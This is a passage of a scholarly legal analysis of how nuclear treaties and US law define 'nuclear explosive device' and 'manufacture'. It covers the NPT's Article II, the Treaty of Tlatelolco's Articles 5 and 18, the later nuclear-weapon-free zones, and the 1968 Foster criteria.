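Other governments judged the event by what India could now do. In *Statement by the U.S. Representative to the UN General Assembly*, Symington argued that other states would inevitably see a nuclear explosive capability as a threat, and that it would start a competition in destructive power. He meant explosive capabilities in general, whatever their owners called them. In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé wanted safeguards in states outside the treaty to keep material from being diverted to "any nuclear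 explosive device", which would extend the wider wording to countries that had never accepted it.

India later developed nuclear weapons, as one would expect from the first two steps of the American argument. One case cannot show that every peaceful programme would end this way, especially since India had a nuclear-armed rival on its border. But the explosion showed that a promise of peaceful intent gives a neighbour little reassurance when the device would be the same whether its purpose was peaceful or military. Shaker feared that peaceful explosives could become a pretext for any state that wanted weapons.

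### The American threshold of one pound of TNT

Devices in pieces, very small explosions and laboratory experiments are harder to classify, because the NPT provides no test for them, though American law does. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defined an atomic weapon as a device using atomic energy whose "principal purpose" is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop a weapon. A 1994 statute on nuclear proliferation, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, has a quite different definition. It defines a nuclear explosive device as any device, "whether assembled or disassembled", designed to instantaneously release more nuclear energy from special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) than the energy of one pound of TNT.

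The 1994 definition depends on what the device is designed to do. A bomb that fails still counts, because its makers designed it to explode. A power reactor produces far more energy than a pound of TNT, but it does not count because it releases that energy gradually. The intended use of the explosion is irrelevant. If the NPT had contained the 1954 definition, Brazil could have argued that a canal-digging device was lawful because its principal purpose was excavation, an argument the 1994 definition would have ruled out.

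| Hard case | NPT, Article II | Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Statute of 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive for digging canals | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Complete device in separate parts | Unsettled | Not addressed | Covered |
| Device designed to release less than one pound of TNT | Unsettled | Covered if its principal purpose is a weapon | Not covered |
| Laboratory fusion pellet without fissile material | Not covered, in the American view | Depends on its principal purpose | Not covered |

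The 1994 statute takes its definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state from Article IX(3) of the NPT, but the treaty does not define "nuclear explosive device", so Congress had to write its own definition. That definition applies only to that part of American law. It does not bind other parties to the treaty or even settle how the United States reads Article II.

### A device in separate parts

A state might make every component of a bomb but store them in different buildings. If only an assembled device counted, the state could truthfully deny having one, even if its engineers could put the parts together within days. That result would run against the purpose of the NPT, but the ordinary meaning of "device" is less clear, since unassembled parts do not always count as the thing they can form. The 1994 statute removes the doubt with the words "assembled or disassembled". Congress has not used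 those words consistently. The 2006 law on nuclear cooperation with India omits them, though it otherwise uses almost the same formula for both "nuclear weapon" and "nuclear explosive device".

Under Article II, it may matter little in practice whether a complete set of bomb parts counts as a "nuclear explosive device". A state that had made all the parts would have great difficulty denying that it had begun to "manufacture" a bomb. A state with only some of the parts is a harder case, and the answer there depends entirely on what "manufacture" means.

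The joint glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states (P5 2022) defines the dismantlement of a warhead as taking it apart into separate pieces, which includes separating the high explosives from the nuclear material. A warhead in separate parts would therefore count as dismantled under the glossary, but the American statute of 1994 would still treat it as a nuclear explosive device. The two texts serve different purposes, since disarmament negotiators need to know when a warhead no longer exists, and officials working against proliferation need to know when one might soon exist.

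The glossary is less helpful on the treaty's own terms. The section of the 2022 edition headed "Nuclear Weapons" includes entries for a detonator, a mobile missile launcher and a missile silo, but none for "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear explosive device". The inclusion of launchers under that heading does not mean that the five governments now regard them as nuclear weapons. The governments wrote in the foreword that the glossary "has no legal status" and does not change the meaning of terms in any agreement, so even a precise entry would not have been an agreed interpretation of Article II.

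### Very small explosions and laboratory fusion

One pound of TNT is a very low threshold. The Hiroshima bomb released roughly thirty million times as much energy, so Congress could be confident that no usable nuclear weapon would fall below the threshold. But some experiments might, and a state could learn from them. If a government adopted the American definition as its whole rule, scientists would know exactly how large a nuclear explosion they could plan without making a forbidden device. Inspectors would also need to know how much energy the designers intended the object to release, which they could not easily learn from examining it.

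The NPT sets no minimum size for a nuclear explosion, so "nuclear explosive device" can be read in two ways. It could cover any device that produces a nuclear explosion, however small, or only one capable of serious destruction. Foster's statement in June 1967 that all nuclear weapons release a huge amount of energy favours the narrower reading, but he was describing weapons, not setting a minimum. A state that wants to avoid accusations is probably safer following the wider reading. A tiny explosion might also be evidence that the state was working on a larger device, in which case the size of the explosion would hardly matter.

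Laboratory fusion raises a different problem because the treaty's wording seems to cover it even though the reasons for the ban do not apply. In these experiments, lasers or particle beams heat a tiny pellet of fuel until nuclei fuse and release a burst of energy. One could fairly call each burst a small nuclear explosion. At the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, the American delegation said that such reactions, contained inside a vessel, do not make the apparatus a nuclear explosive device under the NPT.

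This is a sensible reading. The drafters banned peaceful explosives because a state could easily use them as weapons, and nobody can deliver a laser installation the size of a large building to a target. The American position also fits Japan's 1968 request to keep fusion reactors outside the prohibition. But the position started as one government's interpretation, and its legal weight depends on how far the other parties have accepted it. It also addresses only what the apparatus is, not whether a state could use the same experiments to learn how to design a weapon.

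The American threshold alone would not exclude these experiments. In December 2022 the US Department of Energy announced that a fusion experiment at its National Ignition Facility had released about three megajoules, the energy of more than one and a half pounds of TNT. The pellet falls outside the 1994 definition because its energy came from fusion fuel, not special nuclear material. A pellet containing plutonium or enriched uranium could fall within it.

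## The Treaty of Tlatelolco's definition and the dispute it did not prevent

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, defines what it bans, something the NPT's negotiators would not do. It opened for signature on 14 February 1967 and is named after the district of Mexico City where the Mexican foreign ministry had its offices. Within three months the signatories were disagreeing about whether a state could build a nuclear explosive to dig a canal, a question that a definition ought to settle.

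### The conditions in Article 5

Article 5 of the original text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, defines a nuclear weapon as any device that is "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and has a group of characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The definition excludes anything that carries or propels the device, unless the two are inseparable.

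The first condition separates explosives from reactors. A power station or a submarine's reactor releases nuclear energy gradually, under its operators' control, so neither is a weapon. Enrichment plants and stored plutonium are also excluded, because they are not devices for releasing energy. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is probably excluded as well. The condition depends on what a device can do, so the owner of a bomb with a fatal design flaw could argue that it was never "capable" of the release Article 5 describes.

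The second condition is harder to apply because the treaty does not list the characteristics. The condition clearly excludes objects that no army could use, such as a reactor in a runaway accident or a laboratory fusion experiment. It also depends on the device rather than its owner's plans. If a bomber could carry a canal-digging explosive and drop it on a city, the explosive is a weapon under Article 5, even if its owner intends only to dig a canal.

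But the condition may also exclude too much. The hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952 was far too large and heavy for an aircraft to carry. On a literal reading of the condition, it lacked the characteristics of a usable weapon, although it was an essential step towards weapons that had them. A state with a crude first device could likewise argue that it was not a nuclear weapon.

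The rule on carriers is the clearest part of Article 5's definition. Missiles, aircraft and submarines are not nuclear weapons if the warhead can be separated from them. The casing of a nuclear artillery shell is an inseparable part of it, so the whole shell counts as a weapon. A submarine's reactor is a less certain case, because Article 1 obliges the parties to use all their nuclear material and facilities "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and the treaty does not define those words. The NPT does not impose this duty.

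### The American model and the 1966 draft

Shaker thinks the Latin American definition derives from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the resemblance is close. The Act excludes separable means of transport in nearly the same words. The important difference is that the Act judges any device using atomic energy by its "principal purpose" rather than by its characteristics.

The Act's definition depends almost entirely on purpose. A civilian power reactor is also a device that uses atomic energy, and only its purpose keeps it from counting as a weapon. This test suits a domestic law, since the American government knows what its own devices are for. It suits a treaty much less well, because a neighbouring state can't observe a device's purpose and has to rely on what the owner says. But the Act would easily cover the hydrogen device of 1952, whose purpose was to develop weapons. Each definition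 therefore covers something that the other might miss.

Latin American negotiators also used a purpose test at first. They worked in a Preparatory Commission under Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat whom many regard as the treaty's architect. At its third session, from 19 April to 4 May 1966, the Commission unanimously approved a set of proposals and sent them to governments for comment. In *El Tratado de Tlatelolco*, García Robles (1967) gives these proposals the same place in the treaty's history that the Dumbarton Oaks proposals have in the history of the United Nations.

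According to Shaker, Article 3 of that draft had a subjective element, because it defined a nuclear weapon as a device intended for military use. A device for digging canals was not a weapon under this definition. Article 13 therefore allowed the parties, under certain arrangements, to develop and explode nuclear devices for peaceful purposes.

By February 1967 the negotiators had taken the intention out of the definition but kept the permission for peaceful explosions. Adrian Fisher had presented the case against peaceful explosives in Geneva in August 1966, between the two texts, so the timing suggests, but does not prove, American influence. The new definition could cover the same devices that the permission seemed to allow.

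### Two readings of Article 18

The permission became Article 18. Its first paragraph lets the parties carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, including explosions with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". The same sentence requires them to comply with the rest of the treaty, "particularly articles 1 and 5". Article 1 bans nuclear weapons and Article 5 defines them.

When Brazil signed the treaty on 9 May 1967, and again when it ratified in January 1968, it declared that Article 18 allowed states to carry out peaceful explosions "with their own means" or with outside help, even if the devices resembled those in weapons. Argentina and Nicaragua took the same view.

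The rest of Article 18 gives this reading some support, because it regulates peaceful explosions in detail. A state must notify the IAEA and the treaty's own agency, OPANAL, in advance and report the nature and source of the device, the place and purpose of the explosion, its expected force and any likely fallout. Under the third paragraph in the amended text of the *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967), technical staff may observe the preparations and the explosion, with unrestricted access to the surrounding area. The negotiators probably would not have written such detailed rules if they had expected no explosions.

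García Robles relied on the proviso, which he read as requiring a state that wanted to carry out a peaceful explosion to prove first that it would not need a nuclear weapon as defined in Article 5. Experts agreed that nobody could yet make a nuclear explosive that was unsuitable for use as a weapon. He concluded that no party could manufacture or acquire any nuclear explosive until technology made that possible.

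Japan and Italy attached much the same condition to the NPT, though nothing in its text supported it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco's text does support it, because Article 5 counts a device as a nuclear weapon only if it has characteristics suited to war. The treaty would therefore allow a nuclear explosive without those characteristics, if anyone invented one.

Each reading leaves part of Article 18 with little effect. Brazil's reading makes the reference to Article 5 pointless, since a peaceful purpose would always be enough. Under García Robles's reading, the reporting rules had no immediate use for a state that wanted to build its own device. His reading is still the better one. It leaves the words about similar devices with a possible meaning, because a device can be "similar" to a weapon in its technology and yet lack the characteristics that would make it useful in war. The negotiators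 had also just removed intention from the definition, and Brazil's reading would have restored it through another article.

The negotiators were partly to blame for the dispute. They wrote that states "may carry out explosions", when they could have written that no party may make a nuclear explosive until a harmless one exists. All 21 members of the Preparatory Commission approved the treaty on 12 February 1967. They probably found it easier to agree because Brazil and Mexico could each read that wording about explosions in their own way, although no document cited by Shaker or García Robles establishes this.

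The treaty also gave nobody the power to impose an interpretation. Article 25 of the current text refers disputes about interpretation to the International Court of Justice only if the states involved agree beforehand. Brazil had little reason to agree, because an unfavourable judgment would have ended an option it could keep open by insisting on its own reading.

### The American and Soviet statements

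The two superpowers could not join the treaty, but they joined its Additional Protocol II, in which nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Both attached statements about peaceful nuclear explosives.

The United States had settled its view by March 1967, when William Foster told the ENDC that the treaty would prohibit these explosions unless someone invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon. Because the treaty forbids reservations, the United States needed another way to put this view on record. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, Rusk advised that American "interpretations" would not be reservations and would help to offset contrary interpretations. He wrote that most Latin American governments shared the American view but that Brazil and Argentina did not.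 According to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*, Vice President Humphrey signed the protocol on 1 April 1968, after the interested departments and agencies had agreed on a clarifying statement.

The UN General Assembly's *Status of the Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 2666 (XXV)* (1971) reproduces the understandings that accompanied ratification in 1971, which contain the full US argument. The United States argued that peaceful explosives meet both conditions of Article 5 because, like weapons, they release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and have a group of characteristics that includes "large amounts of energy generated instantaneously from a compact source". It concluded that Article 5 covered "all nuclear explosive devices" and that Articles 1 and 5 limited the permission in Article 18.

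This clarification was useful because it listed the characteristics, which the treaty does not do. But the list is short and was chosen to produce a desired result. Energy from a compact source makes a device destructive, but whether the device is suitable for war might also depend on its weight, its reliability and how long an army can store it.

The American reading had a second weakness, because the United States also held that the fourth paragraph of Article 18 allowed it to carry out peaceful explosions in cooperation with Latin American states. Article 1 obliges those states to keep nuclear weapons off their territory, including weapons held by others. If every nuclear explosive is a nuclear weapon, an American device for digging a canal in Brazil is one too. The United States was therefore treating a device as a weapon if Brazil made it but not if the United States brought it. That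 arrangement makes sense as policy, and it matches Article V of the NPT, which the American statement mentions, but it is hard to derive from a definition that concerns only the characteristics of the device.

The Soviet Union took much longer to join. Shaker reports that it hesitated partly because it saw Article 18 as an obvious loophole for making weapons. It signed the protocol on 18 May 1978 and ratified it on 8 January 1979. In its statement it assumed that the ban in Article 1 extended to "any nuclear explosive device", so that a party carrying out a peaceful explosion would violate the treaty and lose its non-nuclear status. This goes further than García Robles, who left room for a harmless explosive in the future, an exception the Soviet statement does not make. The Soviet government had objected to the treaty because Article 18 allowed peaceful explosions, but it joined on the assumption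 that Article 18 did not allow them.

Neither statement could bind Brazil or Argentina, since an outsider to a treaty can't decide what its members have promised each other. Latin American governments have not objected much to the statements' interpretation of Article 5, however. OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) criticizes at length the nuclear powers' declarations, four of which remain in force, and asks for changes. Its complaints concern the geographical zone and the promise not to use nuclear weapons, not the interpretation of Article 5.

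### How Brazil and Argentina closed the matter

The dispute had no practical test for more than two decades, partly because the treaty did not yet bind Argentina and Brazil, the two states that mattered most. The treaty would enter into force for a state only after every country in the region had ratified it, the outside powers had joined its protocols and all parties had safeguards agreements, unless the state waived these conditions. PNND, a network of parliamentarians, dates Brazil's ratification to 1968 and Argentina's to 1994. Brazil did not waive the conditions until 1994.

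Argentina and Brazil resolved the dispute between themselves. A chronology in Nuclear Engineering International dates the final stage from November 1990, when they issued a joint declaration at Foz do Iguaçu. They set up a common system of nuclear accounting, began inspecting each other's facilities and agreed to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force.

In the *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), signed in Guadalajara on 18 July, each country promised not to test, use, manufacture, produce or acquire "any nuclear explosive device". This wording covers peaceful explosives however Article 5 is read. The agreement's stated reason is that peaceful and military devices cannot currently be distinguished technically, and the promise lasts for as long as that remains true. Brazil and Argentina thus accepted the position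 García Robles had defended in the 1960s, including his exception for a future harmless device.

They also accepted inspection. The Guadalajara agreement created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for nuclear material in both countries. On 13 December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA concluded an agreement that applies the equivalent of full IAEA safeguards to both countries' nuclear activities (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991).

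OPANAL attributes the entry of Argentina, Brazil and Chile into the Tlatelolco system mainly to amendments adopted in the early 1990s. The most substantial, from 1992, changed the inspection rules and gave more protection to industrial secrets. None changed Article 5 or Article 18, so Brazil and Argentina came in without a ruling on the old dispute. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Article II of the NPT forbids all nuclear explosive devices, with no exception for future technology, and a permission in a regional treaty cannot release a state from that prohibition.

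Article 18 is still in the treaty. In its *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (2010), OPANAL acknowledged that the article permits peaceful explosions "under very strict conditions", but argued cautiously that the treaty's ban on weapons "may be interpreted as a prohibition of nuclear testing". The question had by then been open for 43 years. In October 2010, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*, the secretariat recommended that the members study and revise Article 18, since nuclear explosions had proved unnecessary for developing nuclear technology. OPANAL's 2025 account of the amendments mentions no change to the article. The members probably see little reason to amend a permission that nobody wants to use.

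### The later zones

Four later treaties created nuclear-weapon-free zones in the South Pacific (Treaty of Rarotonga), Southeast Asia (Treaty of Bangkok), Africa (Treaty of Pelindaba), and Central Asia. NTI describes Tlatelolco as the model for all of them. All four include its rule on separable carriers, but none includes its condition about warlike characteristics or a permission like the one in Article 18.

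| Treaty | Forbidden object | Purpose of the device | Device in separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco, 1967 | Nuclear weapon | Not mentioned, but its characteristics must suit war | Not mentioned |
| Rarotonga, 1985 | Nuclear explosive device | Expressly irrelevant | Covered |
| Bangkok, 1995 | Nuclear weapon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Pelindaba, 1996 | Nuclear explosive device | Expressly irrelevant | Covered |
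| Central Asia, 2006 | Nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device | Expressly irrelevant | Covered |

The Treaty of Rarotonga covers any explosive device capable of releasing nuclear energy, "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used". The Treaty of Pelindaba repeats this wording. The Central Asian treaty is more explicit and rules out any distinction between military and civilian purposes. That zone's five members have also promised not to research or develop such devices (International Peace Institute, 2010).

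The Bangkok treaty, which covers Southeast Asia, reaches a similar result by not mentioning purpose or suitability for war. It defines a nuclear weapon as any explosive device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner, which includes a device for digging canals. The express wording is safer, because it leaves a government no room to argue that the word "weapon" itself implies a military use.

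These definitions would also cover an explosive that could never serve as a weapon. The drafters gave up the possible benefits of such a device for a rule that requires no judgment about what is suitable for war. This was sensible because, by 1985, the economic promise of peaceful explosions had faded and the Latin American dispute had shown how much argument a conditional permission could cause.

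The three treaties that make purpose irrelevant also cover devices in "unassembled" or "partly assembled" form, so a state can't escape them by keeping a finished bomb in pieces. It might try that under Article 5 of Tlatelolco, because a pile of parts is arguably not yet "capable" of releasing energy. But the three treaties don't specify how many parts make a partly assembled device. A complete set surely qualifies and a single component probably doesn't, but a state that has made half the parts could dispute whether they count.

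At that stage the dispute is about "manufacture", which none of the five treaties defines. Article 1 of Tlatelolco forbids both "manufacture" and "production" of nuclear weapons without defining the difference. A Latin American state that had designed a bomb and made a few of its components would not possess a nuclear weapon under Article 5. Its lawyers could argue about whether it had begun to manufacture one, just as they could under the NPT.

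## "Manufacture": three readings and the 1968 United States interpretation

Governments and lawyers have read the word "manufacture" in Article II of the NPT in three ways:

- On the narrow reading, a state manufactures a nuclear explosive device only when it finishes one, so Article II permits everything up to the final assembly.
- On the middle reading, a state also manufactures a device when it builds a prototype or makes a single-use component, meaning a part that could only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device.
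- On the wide reading, manufacture includes anything a state does in order to get a bomb, so even an ordinary enrichment plant counts if its purpose is to supply one.

All three readings allow a civilian power industry and forbid a finished bomb. They differ on the work between the two, which may take a state many years.

Much of the evidence for who held which view comes from 1968 Australian diplomatic cables, published in the Australian foreign ministry's official document volume *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Australia pressed its allies hard on the word "manufacture" because its government was reluctant to sign. After talks in Canberra in April 1968, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk reported that Prime Minister John Gorton had "a full battery of reservations" much like West Germany's, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history*.

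### Only a finished device

West Germany stated the narrow reading most plainly. On 9 May 1968 its ambassador, Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, told Australian diplomats in New York that the German view would allow "any nuclear work short of actual assembly" of a weapon or explosive device. According to the cable reporting this to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968), another German official, Rolf Ramisch, wanted governments to take every opportunity to establish "the most liberal interpretation possible" because, he said, the Soviet Union had already made statements about what Germany should not be allowed to do in the nuclear field. The German reading was partly a bargaining position, since West Germany had not yet decided whether to accept the treaty and Schnippenkoetter had a reputation as a determined opponent of it.

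Some American officials had come close to the same view. In March Arthur Stillman, of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Australian embassy in Washington that the draft treaty did not deal with research and development, and therefore prohibited them only where Articles I and II specifically did so. He thought one should read those articles "narrowly according to the strict words", the embassy reported to the Department of External Affairs.

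Patrick Shaw, Australia's ambassador to the United Nations, tried to get the Americans to confirm something stronger. In his *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs* (1968) of 2 May, he reported telling Adrian Fisher that, as Australia understood the American position, the treaty would stop non-nuclear states from producing nuclear weapons but not from "improving their capacity to do so". Shaw applied this even to work whose sole purpose was to improve a weapons capability, provided the state stopped short of assembly. Fisher neither confirmed nor rejected this reading, and promised to look into what more could be said. Shaw's account is therefore much weaker evidence of the American position than of what Australia hoped that position was.

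The treaty's text gives the narrow reading some support. Article II forbids a state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a device. The word "otherwise" implies that manufacturing is one way of acquiring, and a state making a device has not acquired it until the device exists. Spies agrees that the two verbs suggest a completed device. But on this reading a state could make every part of a bomb and still comply with the treaty by leaving them unassembled, and Spies reports that the parties to the treaty do not accept that result.

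The narrow reading persisted after 1968, at least for research. According to Weiss, in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Japan submitted a paper on research and development aimed at weapons to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1975. Japan argued that the NPT does not explicitly prohibit such work if the state stops short of actually producing nuclear explosive devices.

### What Switzerland, Japan and Australia wanted to exempt

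Governments with civilian industries to protect mostly listed activities that "manufacture" did not include, rather than saying what it meant. Each chose a different test.

Switzerland's memorandum of November 1967 exempted the nuclear fuel industry, including enrichment and plutonium extraction, as long as the purpose was civil. None of the three readings would forbid these activities for civil purposes. But if enrichment is lawful because its purpose is civil, it may be unlawful when its purpose is military, which is the wide reading. The Swiss probably did not intend to go that far, since asking for an exemption for civil work does not imply that the same work should be banned when its purpose is military.

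Japan's test depended on what a facility was designed to do. The Australian mission sent the Department of External Affairs excerpts from the speech that Ambassador Tsuruoka gave at the General Assembly on 10 May 1968. He first defined the forbidden object as a device designed to release a large amount of nuclear energy almost instantly, with shock waves. He then named three kinds of equipment outside the prohibition, because their designers did not mean them to produce energy "in an uncontrolled manner":

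- fast critical assemblies, which are small experimental reactors for studying chain reactions;
- reactor excursion experiments, in which scientists let a reactor's power surge briefly to learn how it behaves; and
- thermonuclear fusion reactors.

Under this test, a state does not have to prove its motives, because an inspector can examine what a machine is built to do. Fusion was the difficult case. Ramisch told the Australians that Japan was worried about one possible fusion process, whose repeated shock pressures might match those of a nuclear explosion. Such a process could meet the first half of Tsuruoka's definition, and it would then be lawful only because the definition also requires the release to be uncontrolled.

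Tsuruoka also said that nothing in the draft restricted research into "the peaceful application of nuclear explosive devices". If the claim concerns only applications, it is modest, because a geologist could study how an explosion might open a canal without making a device. If it includes research on the explosive itself, it comes close to Japan's 1975 position.

Australia proposed the broadest exemption. On 6 May the Department of External Affairs told Shaw that any research, production or manufacturing process was permissible if it had a purpose other than making an explosive device. Four days earlier Shaw had put the same idea to Fisher, using the phrase "conceivable peaceful use". Enrichment always has a conceivable peaceful use, so on this test a state could enrich uranium for a bomb without breaking Article II. But the department recognised a "grey area" over what would count as actually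 manufacturing a device.

The Australian and Swiss formulas look alike, but Australia's concerned the purposes an activity could serve, while Switzerland's concerned its actual purpose. The middle and wide readings differ in the same way.

### The American reply and Foster's statement

On 13 May 1968 Fisher handed Shaw an aide-memoire, a written diplomatic note, that answered Australia's question about "manufacture". The full text is in Shaw (1968), *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*. On 10 July William Foster gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee most of the same answer. He described it as the American reply to a question asked during the negotiations, but did not name the country that had asked. A report for the US Congress, *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr, 2009), reprints Foster's statement in full as an appendix. Lawyers call the main tests in that statement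 the Foster criteria.

The Americans began by declining to define "manufacture". They wrote that the general intent of Article II seemed clear, but that it was "not possible at this time to formulate a comprehensive definition". They doubted that any general definition, unrelated to specific facts, could deal with all the many hypothetical situations one could imagine. That reason would apply just as well at any later date, although "at this time" suggests that a definition might follow.

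The Australian version then has a paragraph that Foster left out. In it the Americans explained that they had decided early on against forbidding all research and development that might contribute to nuclear explosives. They thought such a ban was impractical because it would have restricted peaceful nuclear energy too much and "would have presented enormous verification problems". This is direct evidence, where otherwise there is only inference, that the wish to protect civilian industry kept a ban on preparation out of the treaty. It covers only the American side and does not show why Moscow gave up its own wording. The Americans also rejected only a ban on *all* such research, which leaves open whether Article II forbids some of it.

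Under the next sentence, which is the one most often quoted, facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". This purpose test relies on facts, so a government can't settle the matter by announcing that its aims are peaceful. It also concerns the purpose of a particular activity, so a politician's wish for a bomb is not a violation if nobody acts on it. The words "tend to show" mean that such facts are evidence of non-compliance but don't necessarily prove it.

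The Americans then gave two examples, introducing them with "thus". Building an "experimental or prototype" device would be manufacture, and so would making components "which could only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device".

Foster's statement could support either the wide or the middle reading, depending on how its examples relate to the purpose test. If the examples only illustrate the test, since nobody makes a single-use component for any other reason, then other activities with the same purpose, such as enriching uranium for a bomb, would also violate Article II. That is the wide reading, and the US State Department relied on Foster when it took a broad view of the article in 2005. If the examples instead mark the point where manufacture begins, evidence of purpose would serve mainly to show that a doubtful object was part of a bomb, which is the middle reading.

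Foster's wording supports the middle reading more firmly. He said without qualification that "manufacture" covers prototypes and components useful only in a nuclear explosive device. For other activities, he said only that evidence of a weapons purpose would tend to show a violation. His statement therefore gives a government much stronger support for accusing a state of making bomb parts than for accusing it over an enrichment plant.

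The component test is practical because an inspector can often apply it to an object without knowing what its maker intended. The word "only" weakens the test, because many parts of a bomb also have ordinary industrial or military uses, and a state that made those parts for a bomb would pass. A state caught with a more unusual part might also claim to have found another use for it.

Foster said that placing an activity under safeguards inspection would not by itself settle whether it complied with the treaty, although it would be "helpful in allaying any suspicion". An inspected plant could therefore still be part of a violation. This fits the wide reading best, because on the narrow and middle readings an enrichment plant never counts as manufacture, so there would be no question for inspection to settle.

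### The list of permitted activities

The statement ends with several activities that the United States would not consider violations "per se", or in themselves:

- enriching uranium in connection with a peaceful programme, under safeguards;
- stockpiling fissionable material on the same two conditions;
- developing reactors that use plutonium as fuel, under safeguards, including research on plutonium in its metallic form; and
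- developing or using fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume, again under safeguards.

Foster's list was generous, since stockpiles and metallic plutonium would both be useful to a state that later decided to build a bomb. It overlaps with the Swiss list but omits the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. Foster can hardly have meant to forbid extraction, because a plutonium-fuelled reactor needs extracted plutonium.

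Weiss objects that the references to safeguards are immaterial. He argues that a state running a truly peaceful programme without inspection would violate Article III but not Article II. He is right about the structure of the treaty. Foster may have been thinking of safeguards as evidence, since a state that hides an enrichment plant from inspectors gives other governments a reason to doubt that the plant is peaceful. But Foster did not say that uninspected enrichment would be manufacture.

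Writers who quote the criteria often omit this list. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton says he had never seen it until he received a copy of Shaker's book. He concludes that Foster thought states could do almost anything short of building a bomb if they did so under safeguards and with peaceful intent. He adds that intent is impossible to determine in practice. His summary is fair to the list but slightly understates the restrictions in the rest of the statement, which can apply to making a single component, well before a bomb is built.

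### Eight activities under the three readings

The table applies each reading to a non-nuclear-weapon state party to the treaty. It covers only Article II, so "lawful" does not mean that the state has met its other obligations.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Wide reading | Foster's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium for power stations, under safeguards | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
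| Enriching uranium for a bomb, under safeguards | Lawful | Lawful | Forbidden | Facts about purpose tend to show a violation |
| Enriching uranium in secret, purpose unknown | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on the purpose | No answer |
| Designing a bomb in order to have the option of building one | Lawful | Lawful | Disputable | No answer |
| Making parts for a bomb that also have other uses | Lawful | Lawful | Forbidden | Facts about purpose tend to show a violation |
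| Making one single-use component | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden | Manufacture |
| Making a complete set of parts and leaving them unassembled | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden | Manufacture, because the set includes single-use components |
| Building a prototype only to test it | Forbidden if it is a complete device | Forbidden | Forbidden | Manufacture |

Foster's answers are definite for the cases at the top and bottom of the table. A complete set of parts is an easy case under his interpretation, because the state would already have violated the treaty when it made the first part that could only be used in a nuclear explosive device.

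The enrichment rows show how the readings differ in practice. Two states could run identical plants under identical inspection, and on the wide reading one would be complying with the treaty while the other was violating it. Inspectors measuring the uranium would find no difference. The middle reading removes this uncertainty by making both plants lawful, but it also lets a state legally produce everything it needs for a bomb's core, as long as it puts off making the parts.

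The purpose test is hardest to apply to a state that wants only the option of a bomb. Foster referred to the purpose of acquiring a device. A government that orders a design so that it could build a bomb within a year, if its neighbour ever did, might truthfully say that it has no such purpose yet. The History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* describes declassified documents in which American officials warned that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons. The warning is hard to reconcile with the wide reading, at least if those officials thought that a state could lawfully prepare with a bomb in mind.

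### Designs on paper

Foster did not mention design work, although it is an essential part of weaponization. A drawing or a calculation is not a prototype, and calling it a component would stretch the meaning of that word.

Some lawyers have tried to fill the gap with the rule on assistance. According to Weiss, the drafters said during the negotiations that a non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive "information on design" of nuclear explosives, because that would be assistance in their manufacture. These lawyers argue that if a foreign blueprint assists manufacture, drawing one's own must be part of manufacture too. Weiss doubts that the rule extends so far. His doubt is reasonable, because an act can assist an activity without being part of it, as selling a baker an oven assists in making bread. The result is still odd, because a state could break the treaty by accepting a design from abroad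 but might comply if its own scientists produced the same design.

Weiss also rejects the argument that the Foster criteria forbid design because the only purpose of design is to acquire a bomb. He cites an experiment in which an American weapons laboratory asked newly hired young physicists with no weapons background to design a weapon from published literature. The laboratory wanted to learn how easily another country might do the same, and had no plan to build the result. He argues that any state could give the same reason for its own design work, and that verifying the reason would be virtually impossible.

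The experiment proves that people can design a bomb for a purpose other than building it, but not that a state may design one as a step towards building it. Under Foster's test, facts showing that the designers worked for a weapons programme would still tend to show a violation. Examples would be a memorandum that set a date for assembly or an order for single-use components made to the design. Without such evidence, design work probably remains lawful under Article II.

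### How much the American statement binds other states

Foster gave the view of one government. Under Article 31(2) of the Vienna Convention, a document that one party makes in connection with a treaty's conclusion can count as part of the treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The records of 1968 show that several governments knew about the American text, but not that they accepted it.

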